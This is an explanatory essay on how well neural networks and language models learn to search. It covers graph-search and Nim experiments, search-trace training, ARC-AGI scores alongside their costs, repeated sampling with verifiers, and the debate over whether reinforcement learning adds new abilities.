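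The Riemann hypothesis is therefore solved by the strictest test in mathematics, but that doesn't mean people understand the proof. Rubinstein is writing an explanation for human readers with help from three AI systems. The second draft is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen intermediate statements that it doesn't prove outright.

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or his computing budget, so outsiders can't tell how much computing the proof took or how much was due to his years of preparation. The proof shows that the problem was within reach of an expert working with Claude, but other people can't yet use it as a recipe for the next problem.

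### Problems that are missing from the record

In chess it took 47 years to get from the slow program to a machine that beat the champion. Averages of such figures are a poor guide to abilities that nobody knows how to build, because every case in this history is here because somebody succeeded. The averages leave out problems that are still unsolved, just as a hospital would leave out everyone still in the queue if it calculated its average waiting time only from patients who had already been seen.

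According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. We can't calculate a success rate from that number without also knowing how many problems the company's models tried and failed to solve.

A list of problems drawn up in advance is better evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about the Riemann hypothesis, in remarks that thezvi quotes. After earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand as the warning sign, so its solution is much harder to explain by selection.

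The seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, are a small list of this kind. People had solved one by August 2026. OpenAI then announced a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Anyone extrapolating in August would have expected about one solution every 26 years. The list avoids the selection problem but gives no steady rate, because the methods changed.

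Shannon, who knew as much as anyone at the time about what computers could do, opened his 1950 paper with another list, this one of eight kinds of machine he thought possible in the immediate future. They included machines that could route telephone calls, do symbolic mathematics and translate between languages. All eight now exist in some form. Programs were doing calculus symbolically by the early 1960s, but translation good enough for everyday use took more than half a century.

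## Experiments on training networks to search

In AlphaZero, people wrote the search program, and training produced the network that guides it. The second speaker in the opening dispute wanted a network that had learned to do the search itself. Researchers have tried to train such a network on small problems, where they control the training data and know every right answer.

### What a network could compute and what training finds

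A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, because every token passes through the same number of layers. That is too little for a long calculation, but a transformer can write out intermediate steps, read them back and continue from there. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that with enough written steps a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a more efficient version of this result, in which a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm in a polynomial number of written steps. Breadth-first search, which explores outwards from a starting point one step at a time, is one such algorithm.

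These theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, and it may never reach suitable ones. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) makes this point about Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which establishes that transformers can represent search but leaves open whether they can learn it.

Parity is the standard example of the gap. A string of 1s and 0s has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, so 10110 is odd. A child can work this out by going along the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Neural networks can also represent parity. Zhou and Riis recount in *Impartial Games* (2022) that people have set the weights of specialised networks by hand to compute it perfectly.

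Learning parity from examples is much harder. Suppose a network trains on random strings of 20 ones and zeros, each labelled by whether its number of ones is odd or even. If you cover one digit, the other 19 don't help you predict the label, because the hidden digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, still looks like a cat when you cover the tail. With parity, a network that uses only 19 of the digits does no better than guessing, so training has no slope to follow, as Minsky expected of hard problems.

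Wrong labels make parity even harder to learn. In earlier experiments by Zhou and Riis, a modest share of them reduced networks to guessing on strings of moderate length. However, PonderNet, a design that varies the number of steps it takes, learned parity almost perfectly, though it failed on strings longer than those in its training. Including the running answer after each digit in the training examples also helps a great deal, because each step then depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, which is easy to learn.

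### Finding a route through a graph

Saparov and colleagues chose a simple search task. Each problem is a graph, meaning a set of points with one-way links between some of them, together with a start and a goal. The network has to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. The same task can also be posed in words. Suppose Alice is a mammal, mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that Alice can shiver, the right first step is to infer that she is warm-blooded. Inferring that she has fur doesn't help with the proof.

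An ordinary program solves such problems almost instantly, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of links. The experiment therefore tested whether training can find a fast, standard method, not whether a network can avoid an exponential search.

Saparov and colleagues trained a small six-layer transformer on 883 million problems, with graphs of up to 41 points. They compared three kinds of training data:

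- Naive graphs have links placed at random. Looking one or two steps ahead usually settles the first move, so long searches hardly ever came up in training. The network did badly on them, even on searches of five steps.
- Star graphs have several chains running outwards from the start, with the goal at the end of one. This network coped reasonably with the balanced problems and less well with the naive ones.
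- Balanced graphs require searches of every depth from 1 to 20 equally often, and their design removes the advantage of shortcuts. This network was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

The researchers then changed individual numbers inside the successful network and watched the effect on the answer to work out how it searches. For each point, the network stores which other points are within reach, and each layer merges these sets. If 3 is in point 1's set and 5 is in point 3's set, the next layer can add 5 to point 1's set. A set can double in size at every layer, so it can grow from one point to 32 in five layers. The network learned this sensible method without anyone programming it. It doesn't always merge the largest sets, because it has more layers than the training problems need. This explains why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps managed 13 and 14 but nothing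 longer.

At each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting weights, on 236 million examples each. As the graphs grew, fewer networks learned the task, until almost none did. Adding parameters did not fix this. On graphs of up to 31 points, bigger networks reached a mediocre level sooner but showed no consistent advantage in getting from there to the full solution.

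Having the network write out its steps, which Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem relies on, didn't remove the problem either. In one version, the network only had to produce the next move of a depth-first search, which goes forward until it is stuck and then backs up to the last untried branch. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder on larger graphs. Bigger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total computation increased.

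Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not give future transformers this ability. They allowed that much larger networks might acquire it, or that a curriculum from easy to hard problems might help. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes as a limitation that the networks were encoder-only, so each token could draw on all the others, whereas a token in a language model can draw only on earlier text. But Saparov and colleagues also tried the design language models use, and it had the same trouble with larger graphs.

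### How the training data decide the outcome

Later work has mostly confirmed that the choice of training data matters and has explained why. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to tell which points in a random 20-point graph are connected. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, they got almost none completely right.

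Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L links, so weights existed that would let a two-layer network handle nine links, the length of a ten-point chain. But some training graphs contained longer distances. The network couldn't get those right by following links, so training favoured the shortcut of calling two points connected if both had many links. When the researchers removed the graphs that were beyond the network's reach, it learned the exact method.

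This can't fully explain the earlier study's failures on larger graphs, because eight layers of merging could in principle cover 256 points, far more than those graphs contained.

Easy examples matter even more when a network learns from rewards. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer rewarded only for a correct final answer. With enough easy problems in training, it learned to move through a graph point by point and could then follow longer chains than it had trained on. As the share of easy problems fell towards zero, learning became infeasible. This is to be expected, because an untrained network almost never earns a reward on long problems. If a task has 30 steps with two options at each, random moves succeed about once in a billion attempts.

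In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that sees only the point it has reached in a tree of possibilities and whether that point is a dead end or the goal. It gets a reward only at the goal. They proved that a simplified transformer learns depth-first search under these conditions if it trains first on trees one level deep and then on trees with two levels. One part of the network keeps track of the branches it has tried, and another detects failure and triggers a step back. The same weights then work on deeper trees.

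This network has learned to search exhaustively without repetition. A tree with three branches at every point and 20 levels has about 3.5 billion endpoints, and the network would have to visit half of them on average. This is the first speaker's program, and it is just as slow. Yang and colleagues also found that if some branches are more likely to contain the goal, and the reward shrinks with every step, training produces a search that tries those branches first. This search is faster only because the network has learned which branches are more likely.

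Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give the most complete proof so far in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, and they checked their results in Lean. Their two-layer transformer carries out depth-first search on graphs with loops and dead ends. The first layer attaches each link's starting point to its endpoint. One half of the second layer gives a high score to every point one link ahead and cancels that score for points the search has already visited. The other half gives a lower score to the point the search came from. The network moves to the highest-scoring point, so it backtracks only when it can't go forward.

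Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient training finds these weights and that the trained model works on every graph of the same size. In tests on 300 random graphs of 16 points, the model eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 situations. But they built the first layer by hand and trained only part of the second. They also used only one graph for training, a short chain leading to a point with several dead-end branches, with its points relabelled in every possible way.

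These proofs show that gradient training can find a search procedure. None of them shows that an ordinary transformer with ordinary training can still search graphs as they grow larger, which the 2024 networks failed to do.

### Nim

Networks trained to find paths learn the small cases well, but networks trained to play Nim struggle even with boards that a person can solve on paper, because the winning rule depends on parity.

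Two players take turns removing counters from piles. A player may take any number from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* sets out the winning rule, which mathematicians have known since 1901. Write each pile in binary, as fours, twos and ones, and count the ones in each column. For piles of 3, 4 and 5, this gives:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
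|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A player who faces a board where every count is even will lose against perfect play, so the winning move is one that makes every count even. Here the twos column is odd, and taking two counters from the pile of 3 fixes it, leaving 1, 4 and 5. The opponent's next move changes only one pile, so it makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make them all even again. The empty board has only even counts, so the player who keeps making every count even takes the last counter.

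Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program by self-play on Nim boards with five, six and seven piles, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Because a known rule determines which player is winning in any position, they could measure how often the network judged this correctly.

| Piles at the start | Possible positions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | about 90% |
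| the same and 11 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| the same and 11, 13 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

A learned network can make a search much worse than brute force if it puts high probability on a losing move, and this happened even on the smallest board. From the starting position, the network put 97.9 percent of its probability on the winning move, which is to remove the whole pile of 9. But with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it put 97.4 percent on taking eight counters from the last pile, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven. More than four million simulated lines of play did not correct the mistake, and the published percentages imply that only about nine of them began with the winning move. The whole game has 3,840 positions, so an exhaustive search would have found the winning move with a thousandth of the effort.

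Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-pile board to test whether parity caused the network's difficulty. They first replaced the network with a lookup table that stores a separate entry for each position. Trained with the same self-play, the table chose the best move about twice as often as the network did. Then they changed the rules so that each player owned certain piles. The best strategy in that game is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

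The controls make parity a convincing explanation for the poor moves on the small board. They don't cover the seven-pile board, where the collapse was worst. The table was also no more accurate than the network about who was winning. The network was small, and the search used only 50 to 100 simulations for each training move. Zhou and Riis say they meant to diagnose a difficulty, not to prove that this kind of program can never master Nim.

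The researchers distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. These correspond to weak and strong solutions in game research. A champion can steer the game towards positions it handles well, so its blind spots may never come up. The researchers also found blind spots in chess, where Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. A conventional chess engine would find it almost at once. Queen Mary University of London announced the paper's publication in the journal *Machine Learning* in *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), which adds that the results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

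### Showing the network the previous position

In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) looked for a way around the parity problem. He proved that restricted networks, with a fixed number of layers and coarse weights, can't compute parity on boards of every size, so they can't even represent the winning strategy from a single position. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

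His remedy is to also show the network the previous position. Suppose a player has left piles of 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 2. In binary, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010, so all three digits have flipped. Flipping the same digits in the pile of 4 turns 100 into 011, which is 3. The player can therefore find the winning reply, which leaves 1, 3 and 2, without counting the whole board.

Riis tested this on boards with 20 piles, using a million examples labelled with the right move. A network given one position did poorly, while a network given two learned to restore the balance. But the method works only if the previous position was balanced, so someone must have done the difficult calculation once. The network only keeps the result up to date. Riis didn't test whether self-play would discover the rule, and he states that a network may be able to represent a strategy without being able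 to learn it.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests the idea under self-play in a different game, Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. The paper also studies Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. Exact solvers exist for both games at the board sizes used, so the researchers could check every move.

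The experiments compared plain AlphaZero-style training, a version that was also given recent positions, and a version whose training included the solver's best moves. The table shows how many of 60 games contained no mistake, with the share of best moves in brackets.

| Game | Plain self-play | With recent positions | With the solver's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 (61%) | 0 (48%) | 34 (95%) |
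| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 (47%) | 0 (46%) | 60 (100%) |
| Connect Four | 0 (79%) | not tested | 0 (85%) |

In Chomp, networks trained with plain self-play usually got the first move wrong. The recent positions didn't help, which is not very surprising because Riis's trick depends on Nim's simple column rule, and nobody knows a comparable rule for rectangular Chomp boards. Square boards do have an easy winning method, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirror the opponent's moves. In Kong and colleagues' example games on square boards, networks trained with plain self-play found the best move on every winning turn.

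Training on the solver's moves helped a lot but didn't always produce an expert. The program that played 60 perfect games on the 10 × 11 board found the best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play. In Connect Four, the trained program still made mistakes even though the solver's moves were perfect.

### Recipes that worked

Some researchers have had more success by training networks on a record of the search itself, including its failures.

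*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, 2024) did this with A-star, a standard route-finding algorithm. A-star keeps a list of places it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance remaining. The team recorded every step the algorithm took on mazes and on Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked spots and can get one permanently stuck. They then trained a transformer to write out the same kind of record, followed by the solution.

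The networks learned better from A-star's full search records than from solutions alone, even though the records were ten or more times longer. On mazes, networks trained on full records beat a larger network trained only on solutions, even when they had a tenth as many training examples. Some exactly reproduced A-star's records, which were thousands of tokens long, for more than 90 percent of new mazes.

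Next, Lehnert and colleagues had the trained network write several different records for each puzzle, and trained it on those that reached an optimal solution in fewer tokens. The resulting network, Searchformer, found an optimal solution to 93.7 percent of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8 percent fewer search steps than the original A-star program. But a network with 15 million weights does roughly 30 million operations for each token it writes, so a conventional program would still finish far sooner.

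Giannoulis and colleagues used a similar approach for Sudoku. They trained a network with 42 million weights on transcripts that begin by filling every cell the basic rules determine. When the rules run out, the transcript records a guess. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the transcript records a dead end, a return to the guess, and a try with another digit. The trained network solved 98.9 percent of random puzzles. An earlier transformer, trained on human strategies without any guessing, solved about 67 percent of a similar set. Giannoulis and colleagues' approach also reached 99 percent on a version of the 3-SAT puzzle in which exactly one of the three switches in each condition must match the setting listed in the condition.

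A network trained to imitate transcripts also learns to make their wrong guesses. In a second version, the researchers allowed one guess per attempt and trained the network only on guesses that led to a full solution. If a guess failed, the network started again. This version solved 99.8 percent of the puzzles, and half of the puzzles took no more than about one and a half guesses. The method works because nearly every random Sudoku has a cell that, once filled in correctly, lets simple rules fill in all the others. Larger problems may not have such a cell, and Giannoulis and colleagues acknowledge that guessing and backtracking soon become impractical as problems grow.

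Each of these recipes relied on a program or curriculum that isn't always available. Searchformer needed an existing solver to write its records. The Sudoku network needed a program to generate transcripts and a verifier to check solutions, and the best Chomp player needed a perfect solver for labels. The networks with proofs of learning needed a hand-designed curriculum. In most of these cases, an ordinary program already did the task better and with less computation, so the recipe transferred a known ability to a network.

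The later stages of the two puzzle recipes are more promising, because the network trained on its own attempts or on successful guesses, and the researchers needed only a way to recognise a good result. They did not show the Sudoku network which guesses a skilled solver would make. This kind of training could in principle extend to problems without a good solver, if the network can succeed sometimes at the start.

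### Reasoning models and small experiments

General language models did far worse at Sudoku without tools. Giannoulis and colleagues gave random puzzles to five models from 2024 and 2025, and none solved any of them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, averaged 510 seconds per puzzle and got 41 percent of the cells right. The models didn't go back and revise their wrong inferences.

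Reasoning models of that period did well at path-finding until the problems required looking many steps ahead. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) first used an existing benchmark, on which OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99 percent and DeepSeek-R1 96 percent. But the benchmark's graphs required looking fewer than two steps ahead on average. The researchers then generated graphs that required looking between 2 and 800 steps ahead, and accuracy dropped abruptly once the number of steps was large enough.

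Accuracy also fell on long chains, where each point has only one link. Since there is nothing to choose, that part of the failure can't be a failure to search. The models were losing track of their position in a long but simple procedure. Rameshkumar and colleagues also examined real collections of facts and proofs and found that most of the problems were shallow enough for these models, but a minority were far too deep.

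These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra's optimality proofs and Claude's Jacobian counterexample, and they don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't explained how much of the searching took place in the models' written reasoning and how much in programs the models ran. Either way, it would be a mistake to conclude from a six-layer network in 2024 that transformer-based systems can't find things in very large spaces.

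The small experiments are still useful for finding causes. Saparov and colleagues could generate as many examples as they liked, so a shortage of data can't explain their models' failures. Ye and colleagues could prove that the right weights existed, so their network's failure must have come from training. Researchers can't separate causes this cleanly in a commercial model, because its training data are secret and may already contain the test questions.

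But the small networks started from random weights and saw only graphs or game positions, whereas a frontier language model has read many explanations of depth-first search and programs that implement it. In terms of universal search, the language model's experience has already supplied most of the bits, while the small networks had to find all of them. Their trouble learning search is therefore weak evidence about a model that has read how to do it. The results about data probably carry over better, because a frontier model can also learn a shortcut if its training problems reward one, and it also needs some successes before it can learn from rewards.

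### Writing the search program instead

A model can also avoid the difficulty by writing a search program and running it. Depth-first search takes about a dozen lines of code, and a computer will reliably follow a chain of 1,500 links. The network then only has to understand the problem, choose a suitable method and write it correctly. This achieves the same ability in a different way, using skills for which there is an enormous amount of training material.

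A model's result on a test can depend on whether the test allows code. Rameshkumar and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Shojaee and others gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle. For some of these, the number of moves grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves. A model that must write out every move can run out of space even if its method is correct. The same models could write a short program that prints the whole solution.

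It makes no difference to someone who needs a delivery route or a timetable whether the search happens in the network's weights or in a program the network has written. If the network reliably writes a program that works at an affordable cost, the problem is solved in practice.

Code helps less when a problem is hard to state in a form that a program can read. Rameshkumar and colleagues also wrote their graphs as everyday sentences about people and their properties, and asked for the next step in a proof. They argue that such problems are harder to hand over to a program, but their sentences follow a fixed pattern, so a capable model could probably convert them into a graph. Working out a character's motives in a novel or planning an argument in court would be much harder to convert, because someone must first decide what counts as a point and what counts as a link. For tasks like these,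 a model still has to do much of the searching in its own reasoning.

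## Measurements of systems that spend more computing per question

A model that searches in its own reasoning can often do better by reasoning for longer or starting again, both of which use more computing. If it succeeds only after using an enormous amount, it isn't obvious that the problem is solved. The ARC-AGI puzzles are useful for examining this because their organisers publish what each score cost.

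### Puzzles that a short program could solve

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that each puzzle gives two to six examples of a grid before and after a change. Coloured cells might fall as if under gravity, for instance, or everything except the largest shape might disappear. The solver has to work out the rule, which is different for each puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. Grids are at most 30 cells by 30, in up to ten colours. Two people who took the original private test scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual contest.

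A short program can express most of these rules, such as "find the largest shape and delete the rest". A computer could list every program built from a set of basic operations, shortest first, and keep the ones that reproduce all the examples. With 100 operations, there are 10^10 programs of five steps, and a machine that tests a million per second would finish them in under three hours. Testing all 10^20 programs of ten steps would take the same machine about three million years.

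*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that the winner of the 2020 ARC-AGI contest scored 19 percent with brute-force program search, and that a combination of such programs could solve nearly half the puzzles. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, scored zero.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and scored 43 percent. Each doubling of the number of programs added roughly the same number of points. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. If beating the test means reaching the contest's target of 85 percent, their estimate implies that each doubling adds about 2.7 points. Knoop and Chollet accepted that a big enough data centre could beat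 the test this way, but denied that this would be general intelligence, since a person thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks those.

They also said, in October 2024, that no existing approach at the leading labs could beat the test. That held for about eight weeks.

### What o3 cost

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 unpublished puzzles. With six tries per puzzle, it scored 75.7 percent at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 tries, it scored 87.5 percent at about $4,560 a puzzle. Using 170 times as much computing cut the error rate by about half. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle for the same kind of work.

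o3 evidently generated much better candidates than Greenblatt's method did, so its approach was not brute force. Newell and Simon asked for this ability in an intelligent system. Even at only 100 tokens each, 100 million of Greenblatt's programs would take ten billion tokens per puzzle, about 175 times what o3 used at its expensive setting. However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not been able to test a version without that training.

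At $4,560 each, the puzzles were "known but out of reach" on the scale used here. OpenAI spent $456,000 on a demonstration, but nobody who just wanted the puzzles solved would pay 900 times the human rate. The price then fell very fast. The table covers the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 tries | 75.7% | $26 |
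| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 tries | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Between the second row and the last, the price of a score in the high eighties fell by a factor of 228,000 in about 19 months, halving about every 33 days. The o3 run with 1,024 tries was a very expensive starting point, but the price fell by a factor of 1,300 even compared with the cheaper run, which had a lower score.

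Cheaper computing alone would have done little for the original brute-force search. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, 228,000 times as much computing would extend the programs it could examine by fewer than three steps. Most of the fall in cost must have come from models that needed far less searching.

Some of the cost also moved from run time to training, which the price per puzzle leaves out. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen many such puzzles. It had learned what kinds of rule they use, though it can't have memorised the answers to unpublished ones. In Achille and Soatto's terms, training had already supplied many of the bits.

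Cognizant trained a network of 75 million weights only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation set, and training and answering together took a little over four hours on one chip. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $13, or three cents for each of the 400 puzzles. The network is a cheap solution to ARC-AGI-1, but it is weak evidence of the general learning ability that Chollet wanted to measure, because it can do nothing else and its designers built in the layout of the grids.

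### Putting the price beside the score

After the o3 result, ARC Prize required every reported score to include its cost. Knoop had already explained why when discussing o1, the model before o3. OpenAI had decided how long o1 would think, and with less time its score would have been lower. A score without a cost is therefore one point on an unknown curve of score against computing. ARC Prize also reports cost because it considers efficiency part of intelligence, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

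Price is an imperfect measure of computing because it includes profit margins and companies change it. ARC Prize has revised its figures for o3 twice as OpenAI's price lists changed. Still, anyone deciding whether to use a system needs to know its price, and the prices made the difference between o3's two results obvious.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The best contest entry that year scored 24 percent at $0.20 a puzzle. According to ARC Prize, in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 a puzzle, and the company Poetiq's system, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, scored 54 percent at about $30. By July 2026 the DeepSeek model scored 61.4 percent at $0.04. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent in November 2026.

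The contest entries caught up soon afterwards. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. Her team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

More refined brute-force search also remains viable at the lowest prices. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search with no neural network that solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. It costs about a thousandth as much as the DeepSeek model and scores roughly a fifth as high. Which system is better depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

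ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The scoring penalises trial and error. The organisers divide the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and square the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1 percent for that level. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

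Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000 when OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Under the organisers' standard set-up, which carries over only the notes a model saves, it scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent with preserved reasoning and 70.3 percent under the standard set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 percent.

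Under the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum reasoning effort was the cheapest of the six, at $26,098, while medium effort cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6 percent. Using more computing per decision reduced the total, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves.

The two set-ups give different scores, so it is unclear which one should count. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected software made specially for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. That standard seems right for deciding whether a problem is solved in practice, since a customer buys the model together with its software.

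### A thousand tries and a way to check them

The simplest way to spend more computing on a question is to ask it again. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is one in a thousand, a thousand tries give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and three thousand give about 95 percent. When p is one in a million, a thousand tries give only about a 0.1 percent chance.

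Differences between puzzles also explain why Greenblatt's score rose steadily with each doubling of k, the number of tries. On a single puzzle, the chance of success climbs quickly once k gets close to 1/p, where p is the chance that one try succeeds, and then levels off. But p varies enormously between puzzles. If about as many puzzles have a p near one in 10,000 as near one in 1,000, each tenfold increase in k lets the system solve a similar number of new puzzles.

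All of this needs a verifier, a way to check which answers are right. If only one of a thousand answers is right and nothing identifies it, a random pick has a 0.1 percent chance of being correct. Picking the most common answer fails if any wrong answer appears more than once. *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared results with and without a verifier. On real software faults, where tests could check each repair, the share that a DeepSeek model fixed at least once rose from 15.9 percent with one try to 56 percent with 250. On mathematics problems with no automatic check, choosing answers by vote or by another model's scores stopped improving after a few hundred tries, although further tries still produced right answers.

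An imperfect verifier limits accuracy no matter how much computing is spent on more tries. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 0.1 percent of tries, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. In a thousand tries, it will accept on average one right answer and about ten wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is therefore right about 9 percent of the time, whether the model makes a thousand tries or a billion. For that figure to reach 90 percent, the verifier could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers, and it would have to be stricter still if right answers were rarer.

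Program search on ARC can accept wrong answers, because a program can reproduce three examples by coincidence and still get the new grid wrong. Lean, which checks formal proofs, is about as close to a perfect verifier as anyone has, so a mathematician can safely let a model fail a million times. A person who wants good legal advice can't safely do the same, because there is no comparable verifier for it.

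### Whether training adds abilities

Developers use the same checks in training. They have a model attempt many problems, check the final answers, and adjust the weights to make whatever led to right answers more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, greatly raises the score on a single try. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes its rare successes common.

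Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models trained in this way with their base models, meaning the same networks before reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did much better with one try per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and then solved more. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Training had made the model more reliable on some problems, but it no longer solved others. The team that introduced the training method DeepSeek later used had noticed something similar in 2024, when training made the majority answer across many tries more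 accurate but didn't raise the chance that at least one try would succeed.

Counting rare successes can, however, give a model credit for lucky guesses. Some of these tests came from the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks a number at random is right once in a thousand tries on average, so with a thousand tries per problem it would get the right answer at least once on about 63 percent of the problems. Yue and colleagues knew of this danger. They read a sample of the rare successes, found valid reasoning behind most of them, and saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing doesn't work. Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied later in 2025 by counting a success only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large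 numbers of tries.

Other replies reported results that are harder to explain as rare successes made common. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. It could then handle longer sequences of operations than it had practised, which a model trained on single operations could not do.

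The two sets of findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so a thousand tries would almost certainly all fail. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 99 percent, it would solve the problem 82 percent of the time. The trained model would then regularly produce a complete solution that nobody had seen from the base model, even though every step was already common in the base model.

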